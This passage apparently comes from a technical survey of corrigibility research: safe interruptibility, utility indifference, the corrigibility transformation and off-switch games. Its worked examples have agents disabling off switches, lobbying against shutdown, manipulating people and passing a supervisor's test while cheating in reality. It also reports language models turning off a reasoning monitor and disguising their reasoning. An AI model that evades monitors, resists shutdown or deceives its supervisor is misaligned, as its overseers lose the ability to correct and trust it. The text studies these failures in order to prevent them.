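The interrupted agent generates the history h, but both values assume no further interruptions. The strong version requires the difference between them to vanish, while the weak version requires only that its average over time vanish. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the idea to several agents learning at once. It says more simply that, in the long run, the learned policy has the same expected value whether or not there were interruptions during training. Because the definition concerns only the long run, it guarantees nothing about how the agent behaves while it is still learning.

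Two standard learning algorithms differ on this point. Both keep a table Q(s, a) of estimated values for taking action a in state s. After each step, which brings a reward r and a next state s′, they move the entry towards a target:

- Q-learning: r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the maximum over all next actions a′
- Sarsa: r + γ Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the next action the agent actually takes

An override changes the next action but not the maximum. Q-learning is "off-policy", meaning that it can learn the value of the best policy while following another. It converges to the optimal values in a finite MDP in which every state is reachable from every other, if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the size of its updates shrinks at a suitable rate. Overrides could stop the agent from trying an action by always blocking it, so the cap can approach 1 only slowly. Orseau and Armstrong prove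 that an exploration rate of c/log t and a cap of 1 − c′/log t leave enough free exploration, where c and c′ are positive constants no greater than 1. The table then converges to the optimal values, the base policy comes to pick the table's best action, and the difference above vanishes.

Sarsa learns the value of the policy it is following, including interruptions. In Orseau and Armstrong's counterexample, an agent with γ = 0.5 can stay put for a reward of 0.9 per step or move to a second state for a reward of 1 per step. Without interruptions, moving is worth 2 and staying is worth 1.8. But in the second state, an override can force an action that gives no reward. If the override succeeds at least half the time, moving is worth at most 1.75, so Sarsa learns to avoid the state where people interrupt it. Orseau and Armstrong fix this with a small change to how Sarsa computes its target, drawing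 a′ from the base policy instead of using the action that the override forced. They call the result Safe Sarsa and prove that it has the strong property.

In the ten-step job, suppose pressing the button forces the agent to idle, but the machine would still reward it for working. Over many repetitions of the job, Q-learning learns a value of 10 for working normally and 9 for disabling the button, so it leaves the button alone. Sarsa's values approach 7.3 and 9 as the cap approaches 1, so it disables the button. If the press cuts the power instead, the loss of reward is part of the environment, so Q-learning also learns a value of 7.3 for working normally and disables the button. The guarantee therefore depends on building the stop as an override of the agent's actions.

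Q-learning needs only a record of states, executed actions and rewards, and Safe Sarsa also needs to sample from the base policy. A harder requirement is that the agent must sometimes carry on despite a stop signal, which few operators would accept for a robot at the edge of a cliff. Orseau and Armstrong also leave open the problem of scheduled interruptions. If a robot is stopped at two o'clock every night, it ought to finish or secure its work beforehand, but an agent that learns to act as if no interruption will come has no reason to do so.

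### Learning algorithms that ignore or evade the override

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, generalise the override to any change between the action an agent selects and the action it performs. Their modified-action MDP adds one item to the usual tuple:

(S, A, P_S, P_A, R, γ)

P_S gives the transition probabilities, and P_A(a | π, s) is the probability that action a happens in state s when the agent's policy is π. An ordinary MDP is the special case where P_A(a | π, s) = π(a | s). The two can differ if, for example, a worn motor keeps the agent from carrying out the action it chose. P_A can also depend on the whole policy, so the model covers a supervisor who tests the agent in a simulation or inspects its neural network before letting it proceed.

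Langlois and Everitt distinguish two ways of resisting a modification. An agent can steer towards states where the modification will not happen, for example by disabling an off switch. It can also shape its policy so that it doesn't trigger the modification, for example by passing the supervisor's inspection. Which of these an agent learns depends on its learning algorithm.

| Algorithm | How it values the future | Response to the modification |
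|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | best next action in the table | ignores it |
| Virtual Sarsa | next action drawn from the agent's own policy | ignores it |
| Empirical Sarsa | next action that actually happened | avoids states where it will occur, ignores it in the current step |
| Evolution strategies | total reward of each whole policy | resists in both ways |

In the limit, Q-learning's table satisfies an equation that does not contain P_A, so its solution is the optimal policy for the unmodified MDP. Virtual Sarsa reaches the same solution even though it is on-policy, so whether an algorithm is on-policy or off-policy does not predict the outcome. For Empirical Sarsa, the equations may have no solution. Evolution strategies vary whole policies and keep the ones that get the most reward, so they find whatever behavior gets high reward despite the supervisor.

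The differences show up in an experiment where an agent chooses to do a task in simulation or in reality, and one time in ten gets the opposite of its choice. In simulation, doing the task properly earns 0 and exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1. In reality, the same actions earn 2 and 3. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor runs its policy in simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the task and the agent gets a reward of −3.

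Each algorithm learned the same policy every time across 100 training runs. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa choose reality and exploit the flaw everywhere, so the supervisor catches them and they earn an expected −2.6. Empirical Sarsa chooses the simulation and exploits the flaw there, earning 0.6. Evolution strategies choose reality, behave properly in simulation and exploit the flaw in reality, earning 2.7. An honest policy would earn 1.8. Langlois and Everitt argue that developers should prefer Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa, despite their low earnings, because they reveal to the supervisor that the reward has a flaw.

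Ignoring modifications can also lead an agent to act badly. In a second environment, a supervisor may stop the agent unless the agent first disables its off switch. In a third, the agent passes a bottle of whisky, and drinking it earns a small reward but makes most of the agent's later actions random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa leave the switch alone but drink the whisky, while Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies avoid the whisky but disable the switch. No algorithm behaved well in both environments, because each either takes modifications into account or doesn't.

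A designer can separate the two cases by choosing which action the algorithm records. If the training data contain the action the agent selected before the whisky scrambled it, drunkenness becomes part of the environment, and a Q-learning agent learns to avoid it. For the off switch, the data should contain the action that was actually taken. This works only when the modification depends only on the agent's action probabilities in its current state. It also requires the designer to know in advance which disturbances the agent should ignore.

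### Compensation at the moment of change

An override does not change the agent's goal. When a button press does change it, the agent's forecasts of reward before and after the press differ, and a compensatory reward has to make up the difference. The online note *indifference and compensatory rewards* covers both cases with one formula. An agent that goes from reward R₀ and policy π₀ to reward R₁ and policy π₁ should receive V(R₀ | π₀) − V(R₁ | π₁), where V is the agent's own value estimate. For an off-policy learner whose reward stays the same, the two terms are equal and the compensatory reward is zero, so Q-learning needs no compensation.

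Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, work this out for POMDPs. Their agent should pursue reward R up to time t and reward R′ after that. Just after t it receives

C(h) = V*(R, h) − V(R′, π_A, h)

where h is the history up to that point. V*(R, h) is the most the agent could expect under R if it went on pursuing R from there, and V(R′, π_A, h) is what its actual policy π_A leads it to expect under R′. Their Theorem 17 establishes that such an agent acts optimally for R through time t and optimally for R′ afterwards. The proof has two steps. At the change, the agent's expected R′ plus C adds up to V*(R, h), whatever R′ is, so until then it ranks its actions by R alone. After the change it has already received C and cannot alter it, so only R′ matters.

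The correction f depends on the agent's first action and assumes that the button is not pressed. C depends on the history the agent has actually reached, including anything a press has revealed. Because of this difference, the agent gains nothing by managing the news if the designer gives it C only when the button is pressed. In the coin example, an arm that presses the button on tails no longer gives the agent the value of heads. The press reveals tails, and continuing after tails is worth 0 under R, so the agent expects 5 with the arm, the same as without it.

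Armstrong and O'Rourke's example is a robot that hands out "18 and over" wristbands at a concert and later serves drinks. Half the guests are adults, and a guest's looks suggest the right age group two times in three. Humans check one guest in a hundred at random, correct any wrong wristband decision and fine the robot 1 for it. At the bar, the robot earns 1 for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband. If it maximises the sum of both rewards, it gives everyone a wristband, because it then expects 0.99 per guest, compared with about 0.50 if it judges by looks. If it receives C between the door and the bar, the reward from drinks cancels out and only the expected fines remain. These are 1/200 per guest for giving everyone a wristband and 1/300 for judging by looks, so the robot judges by looks and later serves whoever has a wristband.

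C also cancels the expected loss from a bad shutdown, so the construction agent gets its thousand points back even if it leaves out its halt routine. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest subtracting only (1 − ε) times the second term, though for a different reason: under the original C, an agent would neither gain nor lose by deleting C from its own program. The total after the change is then V*(R, h) + ε V(R′, π_A, h), which still depends slightly on R′. With ε = 0.001 and a shutdown certain to come, leaving out the routine is worth 10 − 1 = 9 and including it is worth 9.99, so the agent includes it. But if the shutdown depends on a press, the dependence on R′ also gives the agent a small motive to cause or prevent the press.

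Armstrong and O'Rourke stress that where the agent's model of the world differs from the true one, the designer must do these calculations in the agent's model. The designer therefore needs access to the agent's value estimates at every history where a change might occur. The estimate under R must also assume that the agent can keep operating after the press. If the press cuts the power, V*(R, h) falls to nearly zero and C no longer compensates for the loss. For repeated changes of goal, the note *Indifference* also requires every expected reward to be finite, which holds if the number of steps is limited or if rewards are bounded and suitably discounted.

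### Lobbying in the car factory

One version of the correction made Holtman's car-factory agent lobby for an earlier press. That version counted the last step before the press twice. C avoids this double counting if both its terms begin with the first step after the press.

A shorter version of the factory, which runs for six steps and makes ten cars a step, is easy to check by hand. Petrol cars are worth 2 each before the press and −2 after it, and electric cars are worth 1 throughout. People will press the button after step 3, but each step of lobbying delays the press by one step and reduces output by one car. In the traces below, P is a step of petrol cars, L a step of petrol cars with lobbying, and E a step of electric cars.

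| Trace | Value without compensation | Value with compensation |
|---|---|---|
| P P P E E E | 90 | 120 |
| L P P P E E | 98 | 118 |
| L L L P P P | 114 | 114 |

Without compensation, the agent lobbies for three steps and the press never comes. If the press comes with n steps left, the petrol goal would have earned another 20n and the new goal earns 10n, so the compensation C is 10n. With compensation, every step is worth 20 before or after the press, and each step of lobbying loses 2. Lobbying would also lose 2 per step if it brought the press forward.

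Such an agent may still try to influence people, as long as doing so is worth the effort under the old goal. If the lobbying campaign also worked as advertising and raised the value of nine petrol cars from 18 to 21, the agent would lobby in every step before the button is pressed. It would do so for the sales, but the people who decide whether to press the button would also hear the campaign.

### Setting the instruction from outside

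Causal indifference takes the counterfactual reasoning that Soares and colleagues suggested and applies it to both possible instructions. Carey and Everitt, who credit the method to Taylor (2016), state it as choosing the policy π that maximises

E[U_N | do(no press)] + E[U_S | do(press)]

Here do(…) again sets the instruction from outside. The agent's actions cannot change the weight of either case, so it gains nothing by influencing the instruction. Because U_S now has its own weight and no correction cancels it, the agent has a reason to prepare for shutdown.

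Three small cases show both effects: the coin with its arm, the construction agent with its halt routine, and the ten-step job with a hidden fault. In the ten-step job, only sound output counts, and the agent can run a check that repairs any fault for a penalty of 1. Shutting down properly is worth 0 under U_S.

| | Correction f | Compensation C | Causal indifference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching the coin | 5 | 5 | 5 |
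| Building the arm | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| No halt routine | 10 | 10 | −990 |
| Halt routine | 9.99 | 9.99 | 9.99 |
| No check for faults | 10 | 7 | 7 |
| Check for faults | 9 | 9 | 9 |

If something holds the button up, the coin still lands tails half the time and the machine is still faulty three times in ten, so the arm gains nothing and the check is worth doing. The halt routine is worth writing because the value under do(press) includes the full damage of a press, and without the routine that value is 10 − 1,000.

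The online note *two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* shows how a rare random event could stand in for the intervention. A hidden three-sided die holds the button up with a small probability ε, pushes it down with the same probability, and otherwise does nothing. The agent's utility counts only when the die has fixed the button:

U = q [die holds the button up] U_N + (1 − q) [die pushes it down] U_S

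The weight q is a number between 0 and 1, and each square bracket equals 1 if the event inside it occurs and 0 otherwise. The agent sees whether the button goes down but not the die, so whenever the button goes down, it has to act as if the die had pressed it. In nearly all cases a human will have pressed it, and the agent still shuts down. An earlier setup of this kind, described in *the best value indifference method so far*, uses low-probability quantum events to press the button or prevent the press.

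Armstrong and O'Rourke use a more ordinary substitute, the random age checks at the concert. They count the reward for a drink, +1 for an adult and −1 for a minor, only if a human has checked the guest. The robot cannot influence a guest's age or whom the humans check, and it usually cannot tell whom they have checked. It therefore gives wristbands and drinks to the guests it believes are adults.

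*Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* describes what happens because an agent of this kind ignores nearly all of the worlds it could be in. In the worlds it considers, the die determines whether the button goes down, so a person pushing it has no effect. With q = ½, the agent would bet at even odds that the button will stay up when somebody pushes it, and it would nearly always lose.

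The other problem is more dangerous. In the worlds where the die holds the button up, people who try to press it find that it doesn't work, and they may turn to other means of stopping the agent, such as bombs. Suppose they try to press the button with probability 0.3 and then destroy the agent, so that its normal utility falls from 10 to 0. If the agent does nothing, its expected utility is 7. If it can talk people out of intervening by giving up 1 unit of utility, it gets 9. The agent therefore has a motive to manipulate people again, even though it is indifferent to the button.

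A related construction lets the agent's real behaviour determine how much each instruction counts. *maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* scores a candidate policy π′ against the policy π that the agent actually follows:

v(π′) = Σ P(b | π) × E[U | do(b), π′]

The sum is over all possible behaviours b of the button. A policy π is optimal if no alternative scores higher than π. In one ten-step game, the human presses the button once there are eight paperclips. The agent's utility is the number of paperclips if the button is never pressed, and the number of steps it spends shut down if the button is pressed. If the agent is sure of a press, it does best to shut down at once, which prevents the press. If it is sure there will be no press, it does best to make ten paperclips, which causes a press. According to a calculation in the discussion below the note, the agent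 makes paperclips until the press in 5/9 of cases and shuts down at the start in the other 4/9. The true expected utility of this policy is 10/9, while making seven paperclips and then stopping would give 7.

A drawback of any intervention on the button, noted in the same discussion, is that the agent disregards warning signs. Suppose a fair coin, visible to the agent, determines whether the button will be pressed. A paperclip is worth 3 if the button is pressed, and a staple is worth 2 if it isn't. Using the coin to choose which to make would be worth 2.5 on average. But an intervention breaks the link between the coin and the button, so the agent treats the coin as uninformative. It values making paperclips at 1.5, making staples at 1 and following the coin at 1.25, so it always makes paperclips. Similarly, an agent that notices its operators getting worried would not start winding down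 early.

Causal indifference requires the designer to identify the variable that carries the instruction. The designer also needs either a causal model good enough to simulate an intervention on that variable or a random mechanism that the agent cannot detect. Carey and Everitt point out that the method still gives the agent no reason to keep the human properly informed.

### Rewarding the agent as if it had refused

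Hudson objects that Orseau and Armstrong's approach works only if the state space leaves out the agent and its shutdown signals, and finds a similar limitation in a 2020 proposal by Holtman. The corrigibility transformation allows the agent to know that it exists and that people may change its goal. Its first step is to let the agent refuse such changes.

Every action now has two parts, a base action a and a decision i, where i = 0 rejects any update that arrives through a designated channel during the action and i = 1 accepts it. Refusing costs nothing, so an agent with the original goal has no reason to spend effort on preventing updates in other ways. The designer then replaces the reward with

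R_C(s, a, i) = Q_G(s, a, reject) + δ × [i = 1]

Q_G(s, a, reject) is the long-run value, under the original goal G, of taking action a in state s while rejecting updates and then continuing to pursue G. The agent's new reward is this value whether it rejects or accepts, plus a small bonus δ if it accepts. Its new discount factor is 0, which makes it myopic: it maximizes only its immediate reward. But that reward is a forecast of long-run value, so the agent does not neglect the future as myopic agents usually do.

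In the ten-step job with δ = 1, the agent faces these values:

| | Value under the original goal | Transformed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Work, reject updates | 10 | 10 |
| Work, accept updates | 7.3 | 11 |
| Disable the button, reject updates | 9 | 9 |
| Disable the button, accept updates | 9 | 10 |

The agent works normally and accepts the press. It also has no incentive to provoke an update, because it gets δ for being willing to accept one, whether or not one arrives.

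Hudson's main theorem shows that transforming any "basic" goal, one that places no intrinsic value on which goal the agent has, produces a corrigible goal. Corrigible here means that the set of optimal actions would stay the same if the designer could guarantee that the agent's goal survived every designated update. The proof follows almost directly from the definitions. A myopic agent considers only R_C, which contains only the value of rejecting updates, and that value is the same whether or not the updates would have gone through.

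The theorem also states that, up to the first update signal, the transformed agent earns exactly as much under G as the original agent would. Hudson assumes here that an action has the same effects on the world whatever the agent's goal. This assumption fails if people treat a cooperative agent differently, though Hudson expects the difference to favour the corrigible agent. The theorem also holds in POMDPs where the agent can observe its own goal. A further result shows that the agent also accepts interruptions partway through an action.

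In the three small cases, the transformation scores the arm at 5, the same as watching, and the check at 9 against 7. It gives no reward for managing the news because it does not condition on the absence of a press. The halt routine does as badly as before, because an agent that rejects the shutdown never needs it. Leaving it out scores 10 and writing it scores 9.99.

Hudson adds in a footnote that the agent is strictly discouraged from preventing updates only if doing so lowers its reward. The forecast also depends on what people would do after a refusal. If the human in the ten-step job responded to a refusal by cutting the power, working normally would again be worth 7.3 and protecting the power supply 9, so the transformed agent would protect it.

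Hudson tested the transformation in two gridworlds, small simulated environments made of tiles. In the first, the agent has to cross two tiles that each have a 90% chance of shutting it down, one through a designated channel and one not. Buttons can disable both. The agent should disable only the undesignated tile and accept a shutdown from the other. Over 64 training runs, the transformed agent accepted the designated shutdown 89% of the time, close to the maximum of 90%. A standard agent accepted it 6% of the time, and an agent given a large reward for accepting did so 9% of the time. An agent that could not refuse never accepted a shutdown, and in 62.5% of runs it pushed the button that disabled the designated channel. All the agents were first pretrained for 512 episodes in which they rejected shutdown, so the standard agents started out inclined to reject it.

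In the second gridworld, the agent collects fruit, and picking unripe fruit under supervision triggers an update to a policy that avoids unripe fruit. The transformed agent accepted an update in 95% to 98% of evaluation episodes, depending on how much fruit there was, while the standard agent accepted one in about 5%. With a large reward for accepting, the rate was nearly as high where fruit was plentiful (96%) but fell to 74% where it was scarce.

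The third experiment tested three language models, Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo, on 64 coding tasks with tests that were impossible to pass without cheating. The prompt told the models to cheat and warned them that a monitor would read their reasoning and block the code if it noticed. The models could run a command to turn the monitor off, and they did so on 73% of tasks. With a prompt based on the transformation, they did so on 1%, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to 0.1%. This is weaker evidence than the gridworlds provide, because the first prompt gave the models the goal of not getting caught, while the second told them to act as though they would disable the monitor "but without actually disabling the monitor". The drop shows that the models can follow the instruction. Whether training on the transformed reward would produce the same behaviour remains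 untested in language models.

To train an agent this way, a designer needs channels that mark legitimate updates and a predictor of how well the agent would do if it refused an update. When no update arrives, accepting and rejecting lead to the same results, so the predictor can learn from both. It also needs real or simulated refusals to learn what happens after one. Hudson suggests making the "accept" action take effect only with some probability, which decreases during training. Giving the reward after the agent selects an action but before it carries the action out removes the incentive to tamper with the predictor, since tampering would come too late to affect the reward.

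Hudson extends the transformation to new agents in two ways. First, the agent may also reject updates to every agent it creates, so it loses nothing in the forecast by creating obedient ones. Second, before the transformation, the designer subtracts a penalty larger than the whole range of Q_G from the value of any action that creates an agent without the same property. The extended theorem establishes that the resulting agent never has an incentive to take such an action. Its claim of undiminished performance is relative to an agent that already has the penalty, so any benefit that disobedient subagents would have brought under G is lost.

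The extension assumes a known list of the actions that create such agents. Hudson does not fully define these actions but suggests, as a short-term approximation, listing those that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal. In the ten-step job, starting a second program to carry on after a press does not train a network, so a designer using that approximation would have to add this action to the list by hand.

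## The off-switch game when human and agent see different things

Utility indifference and the methods that grew out of it compensate the agent for a shutdown or score its plans as if no shutdown could happen. In the off-switch game, the agent instead has a reason to leave the button alone because it can learn from the human's decision. *The Off-Switch Game* contrasts a human at the switch with a bolt of lightning. Lightning strikes whether the agent's plan is good or bad, so the agent gains nothing by leaving itself exposed. A human who presses the button has probably noticed something wrong with the plan.

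### Why an uncertain agent waits

A robot is considering a single action that is worth U to the human. She knows U, and the robot has only a belief about it. The robot's goal is to maximise her utility, and it has three options:

- act: bypass her oversight and carry out the action, which yields U
- switch itself off, which yields 0
- wait: propose the action and let her decide, which yields U if she approves and 0 if she switches the robot off

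A rational human approves when U is at least 0 and otherwise presses the switch. Waiting is therefore worth E[max(U, 0)], while the better of the other two options is worth max(E[U], 0). The difference is the robot's incentive to wait:

Δ = min{ Pr(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0], Pr(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0] }

The first term is the harm the human would have prevented if the robot had asked instead of acting. The second is the benefit the robot gives up by switching itself off. Neither can be negative, and both are positive if the robot thinks the action could either help or harm her. This proves Theorem 1 of *The Off-Switch Game*, which says that waiting for a rational human is never worse than the alternatives and is strictly better if the robot is unsure whether the action is good for her.

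*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) illustrates this with an assistant, Rob, that may book an expensive hotel for Alice. If Rob's belief about her utility is spread evenly from −40 to 60, booking without asking is worth 10 and asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. If the belief is spread evenly from −10 to 90, Rob is 90% sure she wants the hotel. Asking is still better, but only slightly, at 0.9 × 45 = 40.5 against 40 for booking without asking.

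In the ten-step job, an agent that shared the human's payoffs would also leave the button alone, because the human decides after seeing whether there is a fault.

The argument holds only if the human's response depends on U. If she approved with a fixed probability p regardless of U, waiting would be worth p × E[U], which is never more than the better of acting and switching off. The robot must also be uncertain about U. If it is certain, it gains nothing by waiting for a rational human and loses by waiting for one who might choose wrongly.

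### Errors, costs and the right amount of doubt

*The Off-Switch Game* models an imperfect human as one who approves with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

When β is close to 0 she is rational, and when it is very large she is tossing a coin. In between, she makes most of her mistakes when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, Theorem 2 gives

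Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here π′ is the slope of π, which measures how strongly the human's response depends on U, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because her decisions carry information about U. The second is what it would lose if random events unrelated to U overruled it equally often.

Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, turn this into an exact threshold. The robot is willing to wait if and only if

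|μ| ≤ σ² / 2β

For a positive μ, waiting beats acting by E[−U / (1 + exp(U/β))]. The expression inside the brackets is the product of exp(−U/2β) and a function that takes opposite values at U and −U. Multiplying the normal distribution by exp(−U/2β) moves its mean to μ − σ²/2β, and the average of the remaining function is zero exactly when the new mean is zero. With σ = β = 1, the robot waits if it expects the action to be worth between −0.5 and 0.5. Doubling β halves that range, and doubling σ quadruples it.

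People would sometimes want a robot to ignore its off switch. *The Off-Switch Game* gives the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear and the toddler's judgement is poor, so the car shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

But small errors can end deference even when the human is a competent adult. Neth supposes that Alice's answer misleads Rob with probability ε, because Rob mishears her or because she isn't honest with herself. When Rob is 90% sure, asking is worth

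0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε

This falls below 40 once ε exceeds about 1.2%. If Rob were more confident, a smaller ε would be enough.

Neth uses the same case to separate deferring from learning. A theorem by I. J. Good shows that free information never makes an expected-utility maximiser worse off in expectation, and *The Off-Switch Game* compares its result to that theorem. But an agent that defers also gives up the option of hearing a "no" and going ahead anyway. At ε = 2%, Rob's expected value from booking after Alice says no is still about 2.8, because a "no" is fairly likely to be a mistake, so Rob would be happy to hear her answer and then ignore it. Neth adds that some agents would not even value the answer. An agent may avoid evidence that could mislead it if it gives extra weight to the worst case or is not certain it will update its beliefs correctly.

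Asking may also take time or money. In the hotel example with Rob 90% sure, booking without asking is better if asking lowers the payoff by more than 0.5. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), the human first sends the robot a list of her choices between options, and the robot uses it to estimate her utility. If communicating lowers the payoff and the robot has no uncertainty, it never defers, even to a rational human. The paper also reports 1,000 simulated games in which the robot learned from 30 noisy choices. Robots that kept track of their uncertainty sometimes deferred, but a robot that kept only a single best estimate of her utility, as an ordinary neural network would, never did.

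*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes another way a human can look unreliable. A human forced to choose between two options she cannot compare may pick one today and the other tomorrow. The robot mistakes this for irrationality, so it has less reason to defer to her.

Designers cannot solve these problems by making the robot as uncertain as possible. *The Off-Switch Game* models a robot that receives a noisy signal of what a customer wants. If the designer programs the robot to distrust the signal more than it should, the robot waits more readily but chooses worse actions to propose. The customer does best when the robot's uncertainty matches the evidence, and the loss from excess doubt grows with the number of actions available to the robot.

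### A sign error in the reward model

The guarantee for a rational human assumes that the agent reasons from a correct model. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, examines what happens when the model is wrong. CIRL is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the shared-reward game in which only the human knows the parameter θ. Carey adapts a version called a supervision POMDP, in which the human recommends an action at each step and the agent decides whether to follow it. The agent has a formula for her reward in which θ is unknown, and it learns about θ from her recommendations. In Carey's adaptation, the formula itself may contain an error, but the agent does not consider this possibility.

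In Carey's game, θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ to the human, and a safe one is worth 1. The agent has the correct formula for the risky action's value with probability 0.9. Otherwise, its formula has a sign error and is 2 + 52θ.

| | θ = 0 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Risky action, true value | 2 | −50 |
| Risky action, value to the faulty agent | 2 | 54 |
| Safe action | 1 | 1 |
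| Shutting down | 0 | 0 |

The faulty agent prefers the risky action whatever θ is, so no recommendation can change its choice, even if it is very uncertain about θ and learns θ perfectly from the human. In 5% of games this leads to the loss of 50, which lowers the human's expected reward by 2.5. Even if the other 95% go as well as possible, her expected reward from the game is −1.05.

Carey then lets the human recommend shutdown after the agent starts on the risky path but before the damage occurs. Shutting down is worth 0, less than either 2 or 54, so the faulty agent continues. If the designer hard-codes obedience to the shutdown command, the human can recommend the safe action first, then shutdown if the agent takes the risky path anyway. She gets 1 from a sound agent and 0 from a faulty one, for an average of 0.9.

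Hard-coding works only if the agent cannot avoid the states in which the human can give the command. When Carey adds a route around them, the faulty agent takes it. A large reward for shutting down prevents this, but it also makes the sound agent shut down, so nothing gets done. Carey also tries a simple form of utility indifference, which gives the agent a reward on shutdown equal to what it expected from continuing. This works if the detour slightly lowers the agent's reward and fails if it slightly raises it, for instance because the agent can reuse the button's parts. Each of D1 to D4 fails in at least one of these cases.

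A wrong prior has the same effect, as Carey notes. Suppose the agent has the correct formula and believes that one recommendation in 200 is wrong. After the human recommends the safe action, the agent still takes the risky one if it now gives θ = 1 a probability below 1/52. Her recommendation multiplies the odds of θ = 1 by 199, so this happens whenever the agent's prior probability of θ = 1 was below about 1 in 10,000. Neth regards this as a serious problem for the whole approach. Uncertainty about human preferences was supposed to spare designers from specifying the right reward function, but if signals can mislead, they have to specify the right prior instead, which may be just as hard.

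Carey argues that a shutdown button is meant for when every other assurance has failed. It should therefore rely on a much weaker assumption than a flawless prior and reward model, such as that one small, verified module works as intended.

### An agent with nothing left to learn

Suppose the model is correct and the agent has already learned everything the human's behaviour can teach it about her preferences. It then has no reason to wait for her, because nothing she does would change its beliefs about them. If an agent accepts correction because it is uncertain, it will stop accepting correction once learning has removed that uncertainty. This objection is known as the problem of fully updated deference.

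The agent may be able to learn the human's utility without consulting her at the switch. *The Off-Switch Game* acknowledges that its robot has no other source of information about her utility, and that a robot with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists the absence of such a source as a condition for deference, alongside calibrated uncertainty and a sufficiently rational human. In the hotel example, finding out exactly how much Alice would like the hotel from her past bookings would be worth 40.5 to Rob, the same as asking an Alice who never errs. If her answers mislead Rob 1% of the time, asking is worth 40.09, so he does better by reading the bookings and not asking her.

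One reply is that such an agent overrules the human only when she would otherwise make a mistake, so she benefits. *The Veto Variable* cites work by Milli and colleagues showing that, when a human is not perfectly rational, an agent that acts on her underlying preferences can do better for her than one that follows her instructions. This is true if the agent's model is right, but Carey's faulty agent can know θ with certainty and still choose the action that loses the human 50. That agent cannot tell itself apart from one that has learned everything correctly.

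Another reply is that a robot can know what a human values without knowing everything she knows. *The Off-Switch Game* notes in a footnote that a robot with perfect knowledge of the human's utility function may still lack some key fact, and so may choose something she knows to be disastrous. Such a robot has a reason to keep asking her, but by the same reasoning, a robot that knows facts she doesn't has a reason not to ask.

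### Two sets of observations

Garber and colleagues study agents and humans who each know something the other doesn't. Their partially observable off-switch game consists of a set of states S, a prior P₀ over the states, a set of possible observations for each player, a distribution O(oᴴ, oᴬ | s) that links observations to states, and a payoff function u. A state can include the human's preferences as well as facts about the world. The game has four steps:

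1. Chance draws a state s from P₀, and each player receives a private observation, oᴴ for the human and oᴬ for the agent.
2. The agent acts, waits or switches itself off.
3. If the agent waits, the human approves the action or switches the agent off.
4. Both players receive u_a(s) if the action goes ahead and u_o(s) if it doesn't.

Both players know these rules. An optimal policy pair consists of one policy for each player, which together give the highest expected payoff. The human in such a pair is perfectly rational and takes the agent's policy into account.

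In the File Deletion Game, a human wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The agent has code that works either on 1.0 (legacy code) or on 2.0 (modern code), and only the agent knows which. The four combinations are equally likely. The table gives the payoff from running the code, and not running it is worth 0.

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
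|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Suppose the agent always waits. On version 1.0, the human faces an even chance of 3 or −5, so she refuses. On version 2.0, she faces an even chance of −1 or 5, so she approves. The expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

Now suppose the agent runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. The human still refuses on version 1.0 and approves on version 2.0. The expected payoff is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4, and no other pair of policies does as well. The entire improvement comes from running legacy code on version 1.0, which she used to refuse because she couldn't tell it apart from code that would crash her computer. The agent bypasses a perfectly rational human whose payoffs it shares, which is impossible in the original game.

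The original result still holds when one player's observation is redundant, which Garber and colleagues define as revealing nothing about the state beyond what the other player's observation already reveals. Neither player has to know the whole state. If the agent's observation is redundant, some optimal policy pair has the agent always wait, and if the human's is redundant, some optimal pair has the agent never wait.

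The proof of the first claim starts with an imagined game in which the agent gets exactly the same observation as the human. She can then make any decision the agent could have made, so nothing is lost if it always waits. In the real game, the agent's observation is only a noisier copy of hers, so the best payoff cannot be higher than in the imagined game. Always waiting still achieves the imagined game's best payoff, because she sees the same thing and makes the same decisions.

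In the ten-step job, if the human can see the fault, the agent's warning light gives her no new information, and the agent can always leave the decision to her. If she can see neither the fault nor the light, the agent should decide alone, running the machine when the light is dark and switching itself off when the light is on. A sound step is worth 1 to her and a faulty one −2, so with this policy the remaining nine steps are worth 9 × (0.63 − 2 × 0.06) = 4.59 on average. They are worth 0.9 if the agent always defers to her, because she has only the prior.

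### More information, less waiting

Garber and colleagues show that between these extremes, the agent can wait less often as the human learns more, although one might expect the opposite. In a variant of the File Deletion Game, the computer runs version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code is of type A or type B, with all six combinations equally likely.

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
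| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If the human can see only the first digit of the version number, she refuses on 1.x and approves on 2.0. The agent does best by always waiting, which gives a payoff of 6/6 = 1.

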